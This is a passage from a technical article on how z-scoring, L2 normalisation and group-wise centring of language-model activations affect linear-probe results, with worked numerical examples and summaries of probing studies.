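|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nearest neighbours | No | No | Yes |
| Mean-difference probe | No | No | Yes |
| Linear probe, fixed L2 penalty, fully trained | Yes | No | Yes |
| Linear probe, training stopped early | Yes | Yes | Yes |
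| Random forest | No | No | No |

A researcher can find out why z-scoring changed a result with two more probe runs, one after centring alone and one after centring and dividing the whole layer by a single number. If the second run matches the z-scored result, overall scale was the cause. If only full z-scoring changes the result, the differences between dimensions matter. For MoCo v2, the nearest-neighbour scores already suggest that the cause is overall scale or a large mean.

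Z-scoring should change results least for fully trained linear probes with many more examples than dimensions. It should also change them less when the regularization penalty is tuned than when it is fixed.

Bouwens's study trained linear probes on far fewer prompts than dimensions, so z-scoring could matter there. The abstract doesn't report how uneven the dimensions were at the tokens the probes read, so outlier dimensions, overall scale and noise are all possible causes of the low correlation between the raw and z-scored rankings.

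### What z-scoring costs

Z-scoring gives every dimension the same variance, including dimensions that contain nothing but noise. This is why it made the mean-difference probe so much less accurate in the earlier example with one informative wide dimension and 1,000 useless narrow ones. The loss shrinks as the training set grows, because the estimated class means in the useless dimensions get closer together:

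| Training examples per class | Accuracy, raw | Accuracy, z-scored |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 84% | 56% |
| 500 | 84% | 67% |
| 5,000 | 84% | 80% |

Even 500 examples per class are too few to recover most of the loss. Real activations are rarely this extreme, since narrow dimensions usually contain some information, but the same effect may explain some small losses in the vision benchmark. For SimCLR on CIFAR-100, a task with 100 kinds of object, z-scoring lowered nearest-neighbour accuracy from 55.6% to 51.9%. Nearest neighbours has no trained weights to discount a noisy dimension, so any noise that z-scoring enlarges directly affects the distances. On the same model and data, the same normalisation raised the linear probe's accuracy from 33.5% to 50.9%.

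Z-scoring can magnify rounding errors in dimensions that hardly vary. Suppose a dimension has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and the model stores its activations in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. Between 64 and 128, numbers in this format are 0.5 apart, so almost every value rounds to 100, and about one in 80 rounds to 99.5 or 100.5. After z-scoring, most examples have a value of 0 in this dimension, and the rare exceptions are at about 9 or −9. A probe with few training examples could use these outliers to fit individual examples, even though they are mostly a product of rounding.

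Jung and colleagues assign a scale of one to dimensions that never vary, but that doesn't help here because this dimension varies slightly. Dividing by σ + ε instead of σ, where ε is a small positive number, limits how much z-scoring can enlarge a nearly constant dimension. With ε = 0.5, the spikes in this example shrink from 9 to about 0.9. The right ε depends on the scale of the activations, so researchers have to choose it relative to the layer's typical σ.

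Small samples also make the estimate of σ less accurate. For normally distributed values, its typical relative error is about 1/√(2(n − 1)), where n is the number of examples. That is 24% with 10 examples, 10% with 50 and 5% with 215. With thousands of dimensions, some estimates will by chance be much further off than this. With 10 examples and 4,000 equally variable dimensions, the lowest estimate would typically be about 30% of the true value, so z-scoring would make that dimension more than three times too wide on new examples. With 215 examples, the lowest estimate would be about 84% of the true value, so this error is unlikely to have had much effect in a study the size of Bouwens's.

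Estimating the standard deviation takes far more examples when a dimension has rare extreme values. Suppose a dimension has a value of 100 in 1% of examples and otherwise varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Its overall standard deviation is about 10. A training set of 50 examples has a 60% chance of containing no extreme value, and the estimated standard deviation is then about 1. An extreme value in the test set then becomes about 100 after z-scoring instead of about 10, and this one dimension can determine the prediction for that example.

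When the sample does contain extreme values, z-scoring has the opposite effect. If a dimension normally varies with a standard deviation of 1 but reaches 8,000 in one example out of 1,000, its overall standard deviation is about 253. Z-scoring gives the dimension a variance of 1, but nearly all of that variance comes from the extreme values. The ordinary variation shrinks to about 0.004, so a penalised probe can hardly use it. Dividing by the largest absolute value would shrink it further, to about 1/8,000. Dividing by the interquartile range would preserve the ordinary variation but leave the extreme value at several thousand, which could dominate any prediction that uses it.

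## Which examples supply the mean and standard deviation

The formula (x − μ)/σ doesn't specify which examples μ and σ come from. A researcher can compute them from the training split or from all the data, from one token position or from every position, and from the whole dataset or from each group of examples separately. The probe inputs may therefore be quite different in two papers that both report z-scored activations.

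If every example is z-scored with the same mean and standard deviation, a linear probe can still represent the same boundaries as before, and the choice of examples used to compute them only changes how heavily the regularization penalty falls on each dimension. If each group of examples has its own mean and standard deviation, z-scoring also removes the differences between the groups' averages, and a linear probe can't recover them.

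### One scaler for all examples

Suppose a probe reads only the last token of each prompt, but the researcher computed σ over all token positions. The pooled variance is the average variance within positions plus the variance between the positions' means. If a dimension has a standard deviation of 1 at every position, and the positions' means have a standard deviation of 3, the pooled σ is √(1 + 9) ≈ 3.16. After z-scoring, the dimension's last-token values have a standard deviation of 0.32. For the same effect on the probe's output, the L2 penalty on this dimension's weight is ten times the penalty for a dimension whose mean is the same at every position. If σ were computed from the last token alone, the two penalties would be equal.

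Pooling also includes tokens that the probe never reads, including a first token whose activation has an unusually large norm. If one of 20 positions had a value of 300 in a dimension where σ is otherwise 1, σ would rise to about 65.

Probes on averaged activations can have a similar mismatch. Averaging 20 unrelated values divides their standard deviation by about 4.5, so a σ computed from single tokens is too large for the averages. Tuning λ corrects this if averaging shrinks the standard deviation of every dimension by the same factor. But a dimension that tracks the topic of a text hardly varies from token to token, so averaging barely reduces its standard deviation, and the penalty then restricts it less than the others.

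Similarly, when datasets are pooled, a dimension that mostly distinguishes film reviews from news articles gets a large σ. Dividing by that σ shrinks the dimension's variation within the reviews, so a probe needs a larger weight to use that variation, and regularization penalizes larger weights.

### Test examples in the statistics

The usual rule is to compute μ and σ from the training set and apply them unchanged to the test set. In an example from scikit-learn's *Common pitfalls*, a guide to a widely used Python library, a linear regression has a squared error of 62.80 when only the training set is scaled, compared with 0.90 when the test set goes through the same scaler.

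Scaling all the data before splitting it is harder to notice. In *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing*, Moscovich and Rosset (2019) reviewed 20 papers from *Science* that used cross-validated prediction. Seven preprocessed the whole dataset first, and two of those standardised it. Moscovich and Rosset show that such steps can bias the measured error in either direction even when they ignore the labels, a case leading statisticians had considered safe.

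The bias arises because a test example affects its own scaling. An extreme value raises the σ that divides it, so no z-score in a sample of N examples can exceed √(N − 1), which is 9.95 for 100 examples. If σ comes from a sample with no extreme values, a new example that has one can get a z-score near 100, as in the dimension with rare extreme values described earlier. Scaling all the data together hides this risk, because an extreme value in the test set then raises σ and gets a z-score below 10.

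Including the test prompts when computing the mean and standard deviation has little effect on well-behaved dimensions. In a study with 215 prompts, 43 of them for testing, it would typically change each standard deviation by about 2%. Including them in the mean makes no difference to a probe with an unpenalised offset.

Moscovich and Rosset also studied rescaling before Lasso regression, which penalises the absolute size of the weights. In a simplified version without noise, they proved that rescaling all the data together makes the measured error too high on average. Simulations with five features showed the same bias, but those with 10,000 features didn't show it consistently. The bias disappears as the training set grows if the number of features stays fixed. Probing studies often have thousands of dimensions and few examples, so they can't rely on that result. The remedy is to recompute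 μ and σ from the training part of every cross-validation split, which adds almost no computation.

A scaler that ignores the labels at least can't make random labels predictable. If the labels are coin flips, the test labels are unrelated to the activations, the scaler and the trained probe, so expected accuracy stays at 50%. Preprocessing that uses the labels can raise that accuracy. In a scikit-learn demonstration with 200 examples, 10,000 random features and random labels, choosing the 25 features most related to the labels in all the data gives a test accuracy of 76%, while choosing them from the training set alone gives 50%.

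Scaling each label group separately can be worse still. Suppose a dimension has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 1, and the labels are random. By chance, the estimated σ might be 0.95 in one group and 1.05 in the other. Dividing each group by its own σ moves the group means to about 105 and 95, ten standard deviations apart, and a probe can then separate the groups perfectly. Choosing σ for a test example requires its label, so the scaled activation contains information about the label. Subtracting each group's own mean as well causes the opposite error by removing any real difference between the group means.

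### When the test set has shifted

Standardizing test activations with the training mean and standard deviation can give poor results when the test activations have shifted. Suppose a probe uses one feature, with class means of −1 and 1 and a standard deviation of 1 within each class. The training classes are equal in size, so the training mean is 0, and a boundary at 0 gives 84% accuracy. The table shows two test sets. In one, a new prompt template adds 1.5 to every activation. In the other, each class has the same distribution of activations as in training, but 90% of the examples are positive.

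| Test set | Accuracy, training mean | Accuracy, test mean | Called positive, training mean | Called positive, test mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All activations shifted by 1.5 | 65% | 84% | 84% | 50% |
| 90% positive | 84% | 62% | 77% | 52% |

Recentring on the test mean corrects for a shift in the activations that is unrelated to the label, but it also removes the shift caused by a change in the share of positives. A monitor that recentred on each day's traffic would report about half of it as positive even on a day when the true share was 90%. Without labels, a researcher can't tell from a change in the mean which of the two has happened.

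Choosing a probe's threshold involves the same risk. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) set a threshold that gave 5% false alarms on harmless prompts from one dataset, but it gave more than 5% on safe prompts from another. AUC avoids this problem because it depends only on the order of the scores, and adding a constant to every score doesn't change that order. In the example with the new template, AUC is 92% under either mean, so a good AUC doesn't show that the boundary is well placed.

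### Centring each group separately

Group-wise centring deliberately removes differences between groups. It helps most when a probe has no labels to tell it which differences matter.

Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, used it with probes that learn from contrast pairs. Each pair is two versions of one prompt, such as a film review followed by the claim that its sentiment is "positive" and the same review with "negative" instead. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) trains a probe to give the two versions confident probabilities that sum to 1. A simpler method, CRC-TPC, takes the direction along which the differences between the paired activations vary most. Neither method uses correct answers in training, so both tend to find whichever binary feature is most prominent.

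The standard recipe z-scores the "positive" and "negative" versions separately, which removes the average effect of the final word. If another feature changes that effect, the variation remains. Suppose half the prompts end in "banana" and half in "shed". Both versions of a prompt contain the same extra word, but the difference between them can still depend on it, because a model may represent combinations of the extra word and the answer. Suppose the difference along one direction is +3 for "banana" and −3 for "shed", while along another it is +1 or −1 depending on which answer is true. The +3 and −3 average to zero, so subtracting the overall mean doesn't remove them, and CRC-TPC picks out the direction that separates the extra words. Dividing by σ doesn't reliably prevent this, because each direction can mix many dimensions.

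Cluster-Norm first averages the two activations in each pair and groups similar averages with a clustering algorithm. It then z-scores each version within its cluster:

(x⁺ − μ_c⁺)/σ_c⁺

Here x⁺ is the activation for the "positive" version, and μ_c⁺ and σ_c⁺ are the mean and standard deviation over all the "positive" versions in cluster c; the "negative" versions have their own statistics. In the example, the +3 and −3 now fall in separate clusters and disappear, but the ±1 for truth remains. Averaging the pairs before clustering is meant to keep the clusters from depending on truth, since one version of each pair is true and the other false.

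The table gives mean accuracies for Mistral-7B. The first two tests add a distraction to film reviews, either a random word or the randomly chosen opinion of a fictional expert called Alice. The third uses general claims with no distraction.

| Test | Probe | Whole-set z-scoring | Cluster-Norm | Logistic regression with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Random words | CRC-TPC | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
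| Alice's opinion | CCS | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Alice's opinion | CRC-TPC | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| General claims | CCS | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| General claims | CRC-TPC | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.81 |

The random words lowered the accuracy of both unsupervised probes almost to chance, although the logistic regression shows that the activations still contained the answer. Preprocessing changed which feature the unsupervised probes found, but it had almost no effect when there was no distraction to remove.

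Laurito and colleagues applied Cluster-Norm only to the training data. They z-scored the test set with its own overall mean and standard deviation, because examples from a new dataset might not belong to any of the training clusters. The reported accuracies therefore depend on having a whole batch of test examples, and a probe classifying a single prompt would need a mean and standard deviation from another source. Clusters could contain as few as five pairs, and a standard deviation estimated from five values is typically off by about 35%.

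*How well do truth probes generalise?* compares grouped and ungrouped probes on Llama-2-13b-chat. The grouped versions subtract the average activation across all the answers to a question from each answer's activation. This clearly improved principal component analysis, which doesn't use labels and otherwise tends to find differences between questions. It had less effect on logistic regression, which can learn from the labels to ignore those differences.

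Grouping does not change a mean-difference probe when each question has one true and one false answer, because each question's average enters both class means equally and cancels in their difference.

### When the group predicts the label

That cancellation depends on balanced groups. If some groups have more positive examples than others, their means contain part of the signal, and group-wise centring removes it. The share of the gap between the class means that remains is

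1 − (variance of the positive share between groups)/(variance of the label)

where the label is 0 or 1. For two equally large groups with positive shares q and 1 − q, this is 4q(1 − q). The table applies it to the one-feature probe with class means of −1 and 1.

| Positive share in the two groups | Share of the gap left | Accuracy after group-wise centring |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1.00 | 84% |
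| 70% and 30% | 0.84 | 78% |
| 90% and 10% | 0.36 | 62% |
| 100% and 0% | 0 | 50% |

Leaving the group means in place lets a probe score well by recognising only the group. If the groups are two datasets with positive shares of 90% and 10%, a probe that only recognises the dataset is right 90% of the time. No choice of μ and σ avoids both this problem and the one caused by removing the group means, but balancing the labels within each dataset does.

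Cluster-Norm could have this problem with film reviews. Each review appears in both versions of its pair, so its sentiment remains in the pair's average, and that sentiment determines which version is true. If the clusters separated good reviews from bad ones, the "positive" versions in a cluster would be all true or all false, and centring would remove the feature the probe was meant to find. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the pair averages contain no information about truth. The accuracies of about 0.8 suggest that the clusters mostly followed the random words instead.

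Separate statistics for each model raise the same issue. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to detect whether a developer had answered an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. They z-scored the hidden activations separately for each of 1,500 small classifiers. Without this step, the size of the activations could identify the model. Each query supplied one honest and one manipulated response, so the groups were balanced and the model's identity couldn't predict the label.

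Each model's mean and standard deviation came from all its responses, honest and manipulated. This didn't leak test data into training, because all of a model's examples were in the same split. A second scaler, fitted on the training split alone, then standardised all the features. A real auditor wouldn't know the mix of honest and manipulated responses, but this probably matters little here, since the substitutes were genuine activations from the same model.

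Goyal and colleagues also estimated each model's fairness gap, the difference between its average predictions for two groups of people. For that task they used only a scaler fitted on the training split. Dividing each model's predictions by their own standard deviation would have changed the size of the gap.

Alpman and Altun computed each language model's mean activation over 600 neutral sentences unrelated to the task. They subtracted this mean before aligning the models, so that they could move probes between them without new labels. One method they tested describes each activation by its cosine similarity to those sentences. When they trained it on one collection of prompt injections and tested it on another, centring raised its median AUC from 43, which is worse than guessing, to 61.

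### An offset that matters for only one method

In *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation*, Leutenegger (2026) shows that the same choice of μ can reverse one comparison and leave another unaffected. He revisited his earlier finding that an untrained image network resembled V1, the first visual area of the cortex, more closely than a trained one did.

The finding came from representational similarity analysis. For every pair of images, this method computes the distance between the two brain responses as one minus their correlation across voxels (the small volumes that a brain scan measures). It does the same with the network's activations. The score is Spearman's ρ between the two lists of distances. The table shows the untrained network's score minus the trained network's for each of three ways of normalising each voxel.

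| Voxel normalisation | THINGS, 3 people | Natural Scenes Dataset, 8 people |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.100 | +0.116 |
| Z-scored over all trials | +0.030 | −0.012 |
| Z-scored within each session | +0.005 | −0.012 |

Z-scoring over all trials left an advantage in THINGS because each person saw the 720 images in a single scanning session. That session had its own average response in each voxel, and subtracting the average of the whole experiment didn't remove it. In the Natural Scenes Dataset, people saw the images over 30 sessions, so the overall average was close to the average of the trials in the analysis.

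A profile common to all images can dominate the correlation between two patterns. For example, responses of (1, −2, 1) and (−1, 2, −1) in three voxels have a correlation of −1, but adding the profile (10, 0, −10) to both gives (11, −2, −9) and (9, 2, −11), whose correlation is 0.94. Differences between image pairs then depend largely on how strongly each image drives the common profile. Leutenegger found that this response strength dominated the brain's distances and affected the untrained network's distances more than the trained network's. Removing it from both the brain and the networks changed the +0.116 to −0.009, although in THINGS an unexplained +0.021 of the +0.100 remained.

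Ridge regression, which is linear regression with an L2 penalty, gave the trained network the higher score in both datasets. It predicts each voxel's response separately from the network's activations, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual responses across images. The common profile adds the same number to a voxel's response to every image, so the intercept accounts for it and the score doesn't change.

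Most of the similarity analyses were exploratory, but Leutenegger had predicted the reversal in the Natural Scenes Dataset before loading its unnormalised responses, and it appeared in all eight people. The effect of normalisation is therefore fairly secure, even though the scores were low. The equivalent contrast in probing is between a cosine-similarity probe, whose results a common offset can distort, and a linear probe with an intercept.

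The intercept absorbs an offset completely only if it has no penalty and training fits it fully. Alpman and Altun point out that liblinear, a common solver for logistic regression, penalises the intercept, so the choice between the training mean and the neutral-text mean can change the probe's weights.

Slow training can have a similar effect. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), the optimiser moved the intercept of a linear regression probe by about 0.001 per step, so the intercept could move a total of 0.66 to 4.25 over all of training, depending on the task. For three of the 12 tasks, the average target was farther from zero than the intercept could move, and the predictions never reached it. Subtracting the training-set mean from the training and test targets brought the variance explained on held-out data back above zero.

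## Normalising each example separately

L2 normalisation divides each activation x by its own length ‖x‖, so it doesn't require choosing which examples to compute a mean and standard deviation from. But it discards the length and changes which boundaries a linear probe can represent.

### From a flat boundary to a cone

L2 normalisation maps an activation x to u = x/‖x‖. This map isn't linear, because doubling x leaves u unchanged. The effect of a small change also depends on x. *Chaos in reason* (2026) derives this for RMSNorm, which removes the part of a change that points along x and divides the rest by x's RMS. L2 normalisation does the same but divides by x's length. Adding (0.03, 0.04) to (3, 4) leaves u unchanged, because the change points along (3, 4). Adding (−0.04, 0.03), which is at right angles to (3, 4), moves u by 0.01. Adding the same vector to (6, 8) moves u by only 0.005.

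A two-class probe on unit vectors has the boundary w·u + b = 0. Multiplying by ‖x‖ expresses it in terms of the raw activation:

w·x + b‖x‖ = 0

If b is zero, the length drops out, and the probe classifies every example the same way before and after normalisation. If b isn't zero, the boundary consists of all activations at one fixed angle to w, the angle whose cosine is −b/‖w‖. This is a cone with its tip at zero. (If b is larger in size than ‖w‖, no such angle exists and every example gets the same class.)

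A cone can separate some classes that a flat boundary can't. Suppose the positive examples are (1, 0) and (10, 0), and the negative examples are (5, 8.66) and (5, −8.66). The midpoint of the negatives, (5, 0), lies between the two positives, so no straight line separates the classes. After normalisation, both positives become (1, 0) and the negatives become (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87). The boundary u₁ = 0.75 then separates them, where u₁ is the first coordinate of the normalised example.

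If all activations had the same length r, the term b‖x‖ would equal br for every example, and the cone would classify them exactly as a flat boundary does. The more the lengths vary, the more the two boundaries differ. The offset b is rarely zero in practice, because activations in language models share a large mean that the probe has to compensate for.

### Long examples and the penalty

Normalisation also changes how much each example influences the fit. In logistic regression, each example moves the weights along its activation vector, by an amount proportional to the vector's length times the error in the predicted probability. Examples with long activation vectors therefore have the most influence at the start of training, when all the errors are about the same size.

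The effect is easiest to see in class means. If nine activations in a class are (1, 0) and the tenth is (0, 100), the mean is (0.9, 10), which is 85 degrees away from the nine. If each activation is first scaled to length 1, the mean is (0.9, 0.1), which is 6 degrees away. Scaling helps if the long activation is an accident of formatting, but it hurts if the property is clearest in long activations.

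The effect on the L2 penalty is easier to overlook. A z-scored activation with d dimensions has a typical length of √d, while an L2-normalised one has a length of 1. With 4,096 dimensions, the normalised activations are about 64 times smaller, so the probe needs weights about 64 times larger to produce the same outputs. Because the penalty squares the weights, it is then about 4,096 times larger for the same λ. Switching from z-scoring to L2 normalisation without retuning λ therefore changes the regularisation strength as well as the normalisation.

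### Outlier dimensions and the order of operations

When one coordinate is much larger than the rest, the vector's length is roughly the size of that coordinate. Dividing by the length therefore sets that coordinate to about 1 or −1 and divides the others by roughly its original size. For example, (100, 2, 1) becomes (1.00, 0.020, 0.010), while (50, 2, 1) becomes (1.00, 0.040, 0.020). The two examples have the same last two coordinates before normalisation, but afterwards those of the second example are twice as large.

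*Shallow Encoding Emits Deep Memories* (2026) proves a general version of this for attention heads that apply RMSNorm to their output. Suppose x is the sum of a large part p and a smaller part q at right angles to it. In terms of L2 normalisation, the result is

x/‖x‖ ≈ p/‖p‖ + q/‖p‖

with an error of at most t²/2, where t = ‖q‖/‖p‖. If the large part is ten times the size of the rest, the error is at most 0.005. Since outlier dimensions in some models respond strongly to full stops, the punctuation of a prompt could rescale all its other coordinates.

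Z-scoring prevents this only if it comes before L2 normalisation. In the four activations below, the first dimension is an outlier and the second determines the label.

| Activation | Label | Z-scored, then L2-normalised | L2-normalised, then z-scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| (100, 2) | positive | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.39, −0.23) |
| (50, 2) | positive | (−0.71, 0.71) | (−1.69, 1.61) |
| (100, 1) | negative | (0.71, −0.71) | (0.91, −1.15) |
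| (50, 1) | negative | (−0.71, −0.71) | (0.39, −0.23) |

If z-scoring comes first, the sign of the second coordinate gives the label. But if L2 normalisation comes first, (100, 2) and (50, 1) become the same vector, because one is twice the other, and no later step can separate them. L2 normalisation of raw activations keeps each vector's direction from zero. Z-scoring first changes this to the direction from the dataset's mean, so the result also depends on the other examples.

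The order of normalising and averaging also matters for probes on averaged activations. Suppose a prompt has 20 tokens and the first token's activation is 310 times as long as each of the others, as the longest first-token activations in Llama-3.1-8B are. If a researcher averages the activations and then normalises, the result points within 4 degrees of the first token's direction for every such prompt. Normalising each activation before averaging gives all 20 tokens equal weight.

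### Probes on direction and probes on length

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested how much accuracy a probe loses when it can't use the activation's length. They trained linear probes on raw activations, on unit-length activations, and on the length alone, using activations from seven language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The four datasets covered truthfulness (TruthfulQA), toxicity (CivilComments), and sentiment in short and long texts (SST-2 and IMDB). The table shows the probes' accuracies averaged over the four datasets.

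| Model | Raw | Unit length | Length alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 88.3% | 88.4% | 48.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 86.7% | 86.5% | 52.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.5% | 86.6% | 53.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 82.4% | 82.2% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 81.2% | 81.3% | 51.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 77.3% | 77.6% | 54.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 67.6% | 67.2% | 49.6% |

Across the 28 combinations of model and dataset, normalisation changed accuracy by 0.3 points on average and by 0.9 at most. It raised accuracy in 10 cases and lowered it in 13. Accuracy at each layer was also nearly the same for raw and unit-length activations. A linear probe given only the length of each activation scored between 45% and 58%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Such a probe can only detect that one class tends to have longer activations than the other, so it would miss a class that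 had both unusually short and unusually long ones.

Normalisation can help more when a method reduces each activation to a single projection. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) projects each layer's activation onto a direction for harmfulness and trains a small classifier on the projections. Scaling the directions to length 1 raised the classifier's F1 score by 0.5 to 0.8 points in three models, and scaling the activations as well added another 1.2 to 1.5. A projection depends on both alignment and length, and the classifier can't easily separate the two without the rest of the activation. A probe trained on the full activation learns its own weights and depends less on the rescaling.

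### Where lengths vary

Near-identical accuracies are weak evidence if the lengths hardly varied in the first place. Aparin and Gaintseva measured this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the lengths divided by their mean, on ten collections of text. These are their averages for four of the models, three quarters of the way through the network:

| Model | Last prompt token | All prompt tokens | Generated tokens |
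|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.2% | 478.8% | 11.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.0% | 140.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.8% | 126.1% | 89.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 52.7% | 99.6% | 21.1% |

At the last prompt token, L2-normalising the activations of the Llama and Qwen models is close to dividing every activation by the same constant, so it probably doesn't change a well-trained probe much.

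Gemma is the harder test because its activation lengths varied by 17% on biomedical questions and by 88% on scientific papers, which Aparin and Gaintseva attribute to where the model applies its own normalisation. L2 normalisation still changed accuracy by less than a point on every dataset, which is much better evidence that direction is enough for these concepts. However, the Gemma probes were oddly inaccurate overall. On SST-2 they scored 71.6%, compared with 88.9% for a Llama model with about a ninth as many parameters. If uneven dimensions or poor training lowered their accuracy, L2 normalisation would not necessarily have helped, and the comparison would apply only to the part of the signal that both probes found.

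The large values for all prompt tokens come mostly from the start of the prompt, where the first token's activation has a disproportionately large norm in Llama and Qwen. One token in 50 with 100 times the usual norm would alone give a coefficient of variation of 465%. L2 normalisation can therefore be a small or a drastic change within the same model, depending on which tokens the probe reads.

### Close accuracies and a low rank agreement

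Aparin and Gaintseva compared raw activations with unit-length ones, so only length changed. Bouwens compared z-scored activations with L2-normalised ones and found a correlation of 0.101 between their category rankings. Besides changing length, switching from z-scoring to L2 normalisation undoes the centring and the rescaling of each dimension, and with a fixed λ it makes the penalty far stronger. Any of these could reorder categories even if length carried no information, so the low correlation doesn't necessarily conflict with Aparin and Gaintseva's results. The correlation between Bouwens's raw and L2-normalised rankings would isolate the effect of length, but the abstract doesn't include it.

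The two studies also used different amounts of data. Aparin and Gaintseva drew 256 pairs of positive and negative examples per dataset just to compute their steering directions, while Bouwens had about 13 prompts per category and 16 classes to tell apart.

Even accuracies that barely change don't fix an order. The four datasets keep the same order under raw and unit-length activations in all seven models, because their accuracies are mostly several points apart. Ranking the models on CivilComments is less stable:

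| Model | Raw | Rank | Unit length | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 84.0% | 1.5 | 83.9% | 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.0% | 1.5 | 84.0% | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 83.9% | 3 | 84.5% | 1 |

No accuracy in the table changes by more than 0.6 points, yet ρ for these three models is −0.87. When the other four models are included, whose scores are further apart, ρ is 0.88. Sixteen categories with similar accuracies could behave like the top three models, so ρ could be near zero even if each accuracy barely changes.

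### Properties that length carries

One would expect to find truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment in an activation's direction, but word frequency is a better candidate for its length. *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain* (Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira, 2022) found that the squared length of a word's embedding measures how much the word reveals about the words around it. A common word such as "the" reveals little because it appears in almost any context. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) found that rarer words in BERT have longer transformed vectors, which are the vectors that attention adds up. It reports a correlation of 0.75 between a word's frequency rank and the length of this vector.

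Even so, a probe for word frequency would probably still work after normalisation. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) found a correlation of −0.63 in GPT-2 between how often a token occurs and the variance of its embedding's entries. LayerNorm makes the embeddings equally long, but the token's frequency can still be recovered. One attention head in the first layer computes a score from the normalised embedding alone, and that score correlates with frequency at −0.68.

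Results for part of speech are similar. In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) probed Pythia-410M and got 82.3% accuracy from the full activation, 81.6% from its direction alone and 29.7% from its length alone, where guessing gives 16.7%. Length contains some information about part of speech, but nearly all of it is also in the direction, so discarding length lowers accuracy by only 0.7 points.

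Their study also shows that probe accuracy is a poor guide to what the model uses. Stretching or shrinking activations in the middle layers lowered accuracy on subject–verb agreement from 89.5% to 69.1%, while moving them the same distance by rotation lowered it only to 87.9%. Rotation did more damage to next-word prediction, though that result was reversed in TinyLlama.

Length also varies with what the model is doing. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) found in *The Tell-Tale Norm* that Qwen3 models had longer activations when they reasoned step by step than when they answered directly. In the last quarter of the layers, length correlated at 0.52 to 0.67 with output entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. In their analysis, reasoning adds a component roughly at right angles to the rest of the activation, which changes its direction as well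 as its length. Adding a component of length 5 to an activation of length 10 makes it only 12% longer but turns it by 27 degrees, so a probe on unit vectors may have a larger change to detect than a probe on length.

The same goes for neurons that control confidence. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes neurons that add a large vector in directions with almost no direct effect on the output. The final LayerNorm then shrinks the rest of the activation, which makes the model's predictions less certain. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) confirms this mechanism by showing that removing the top three such neurons barely changes the loss in versions of GPT-2 fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm. Normalising each example removes the extra length these neurons create, but their vector still makes up a larger share of the activation.

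Shaffy and colleagues work out exactly how a quantity carried by length can survive as an angle. In their one-layer attention model, the vector before normalisation is A + nC, where A is constant, C is at right angles to A, and n is the number to be counted. After normalisation, n determines the angle from A:

θ = arctan(ωn), with ω = ‖C‖/‖A‖

If ω = 0.01, a count of 10 gives an angle of 5.7 degrees, 100 gives 45 degrees, and 1,000 gives 84.3 degrees. Each increase of one in the count n changes the angle less as n grows, so large counts are harder to tell apart, but no two counts give the same angle. Without the constant A, every count would give the same direction. L2 normalisation therefore completely removes only properties that scale the whole activation.

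L2 normalisation may remove useful information from the embeddings of image models trained to compare directions. *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) trained SimCLR and SimSiam on one set of images and found shorter embeddings for images less like the training data. The training objective depends only on the angles between embeddings, so their length can vary with how familiar an image is. A probe for familiarity would therefore probably lose accuracy under L2 normalisation, unless the embedding's direction also encodes familiarity.

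### The model's own normalisation

In a pre-layernorm model, each block receives normalised activations already, so a researcher who wants to know what information the next block has can probe those instead. For RMSNorm, *MXNorm* (2026) gives the block's input in dimension j as

γ_j × √d × x_j/‖x‖

where γ_j is a learned gain. Without the gain, a probe can represent the same boundaries as after L2 normalisation, but the factor √d makes a fixed λ d times weaker. The gain also leaves the possible boundaries unchanged as long as no γ_j is zero, but it changes the penalty on each dimension. A gain of 0.1, for example, multiplies the penalty for using that dimension by 100. Probing after the gain thus favours the dimensions that the model itself amplifies. The attention and feed-forward parts of a layer have separate gains, so they can favour different ones.

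*Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) compares raw and layer-normalised activations in GPT-2. It uses structural probes, which apply a linear map to the activations and recover a sentence's grammatical links from the resulting distances between words. The best score was 0.7755 with raw activations, at the 16th point along the residual stream, and 0.7741 with normalised ones, at the 15th. Normalisation lowered the score by 0.005 on average, and the difference exceeded 0.015 only at the deepest points, where raw activations grow sharply. Normalisation therefore changes which layer would be reported as best, even though the two peak scores differ by only 0.0014.

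Whether normalised activations match what a block receives depends on the model. According to *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), Llama-3.1 normalises the input to each block, while OLMo-2 and OLMo-3 normalise the block's output before adding it to the residual stream. A block in OLMo-2 therefore receives the unnormalised stream, so raw activations match its input more closely.

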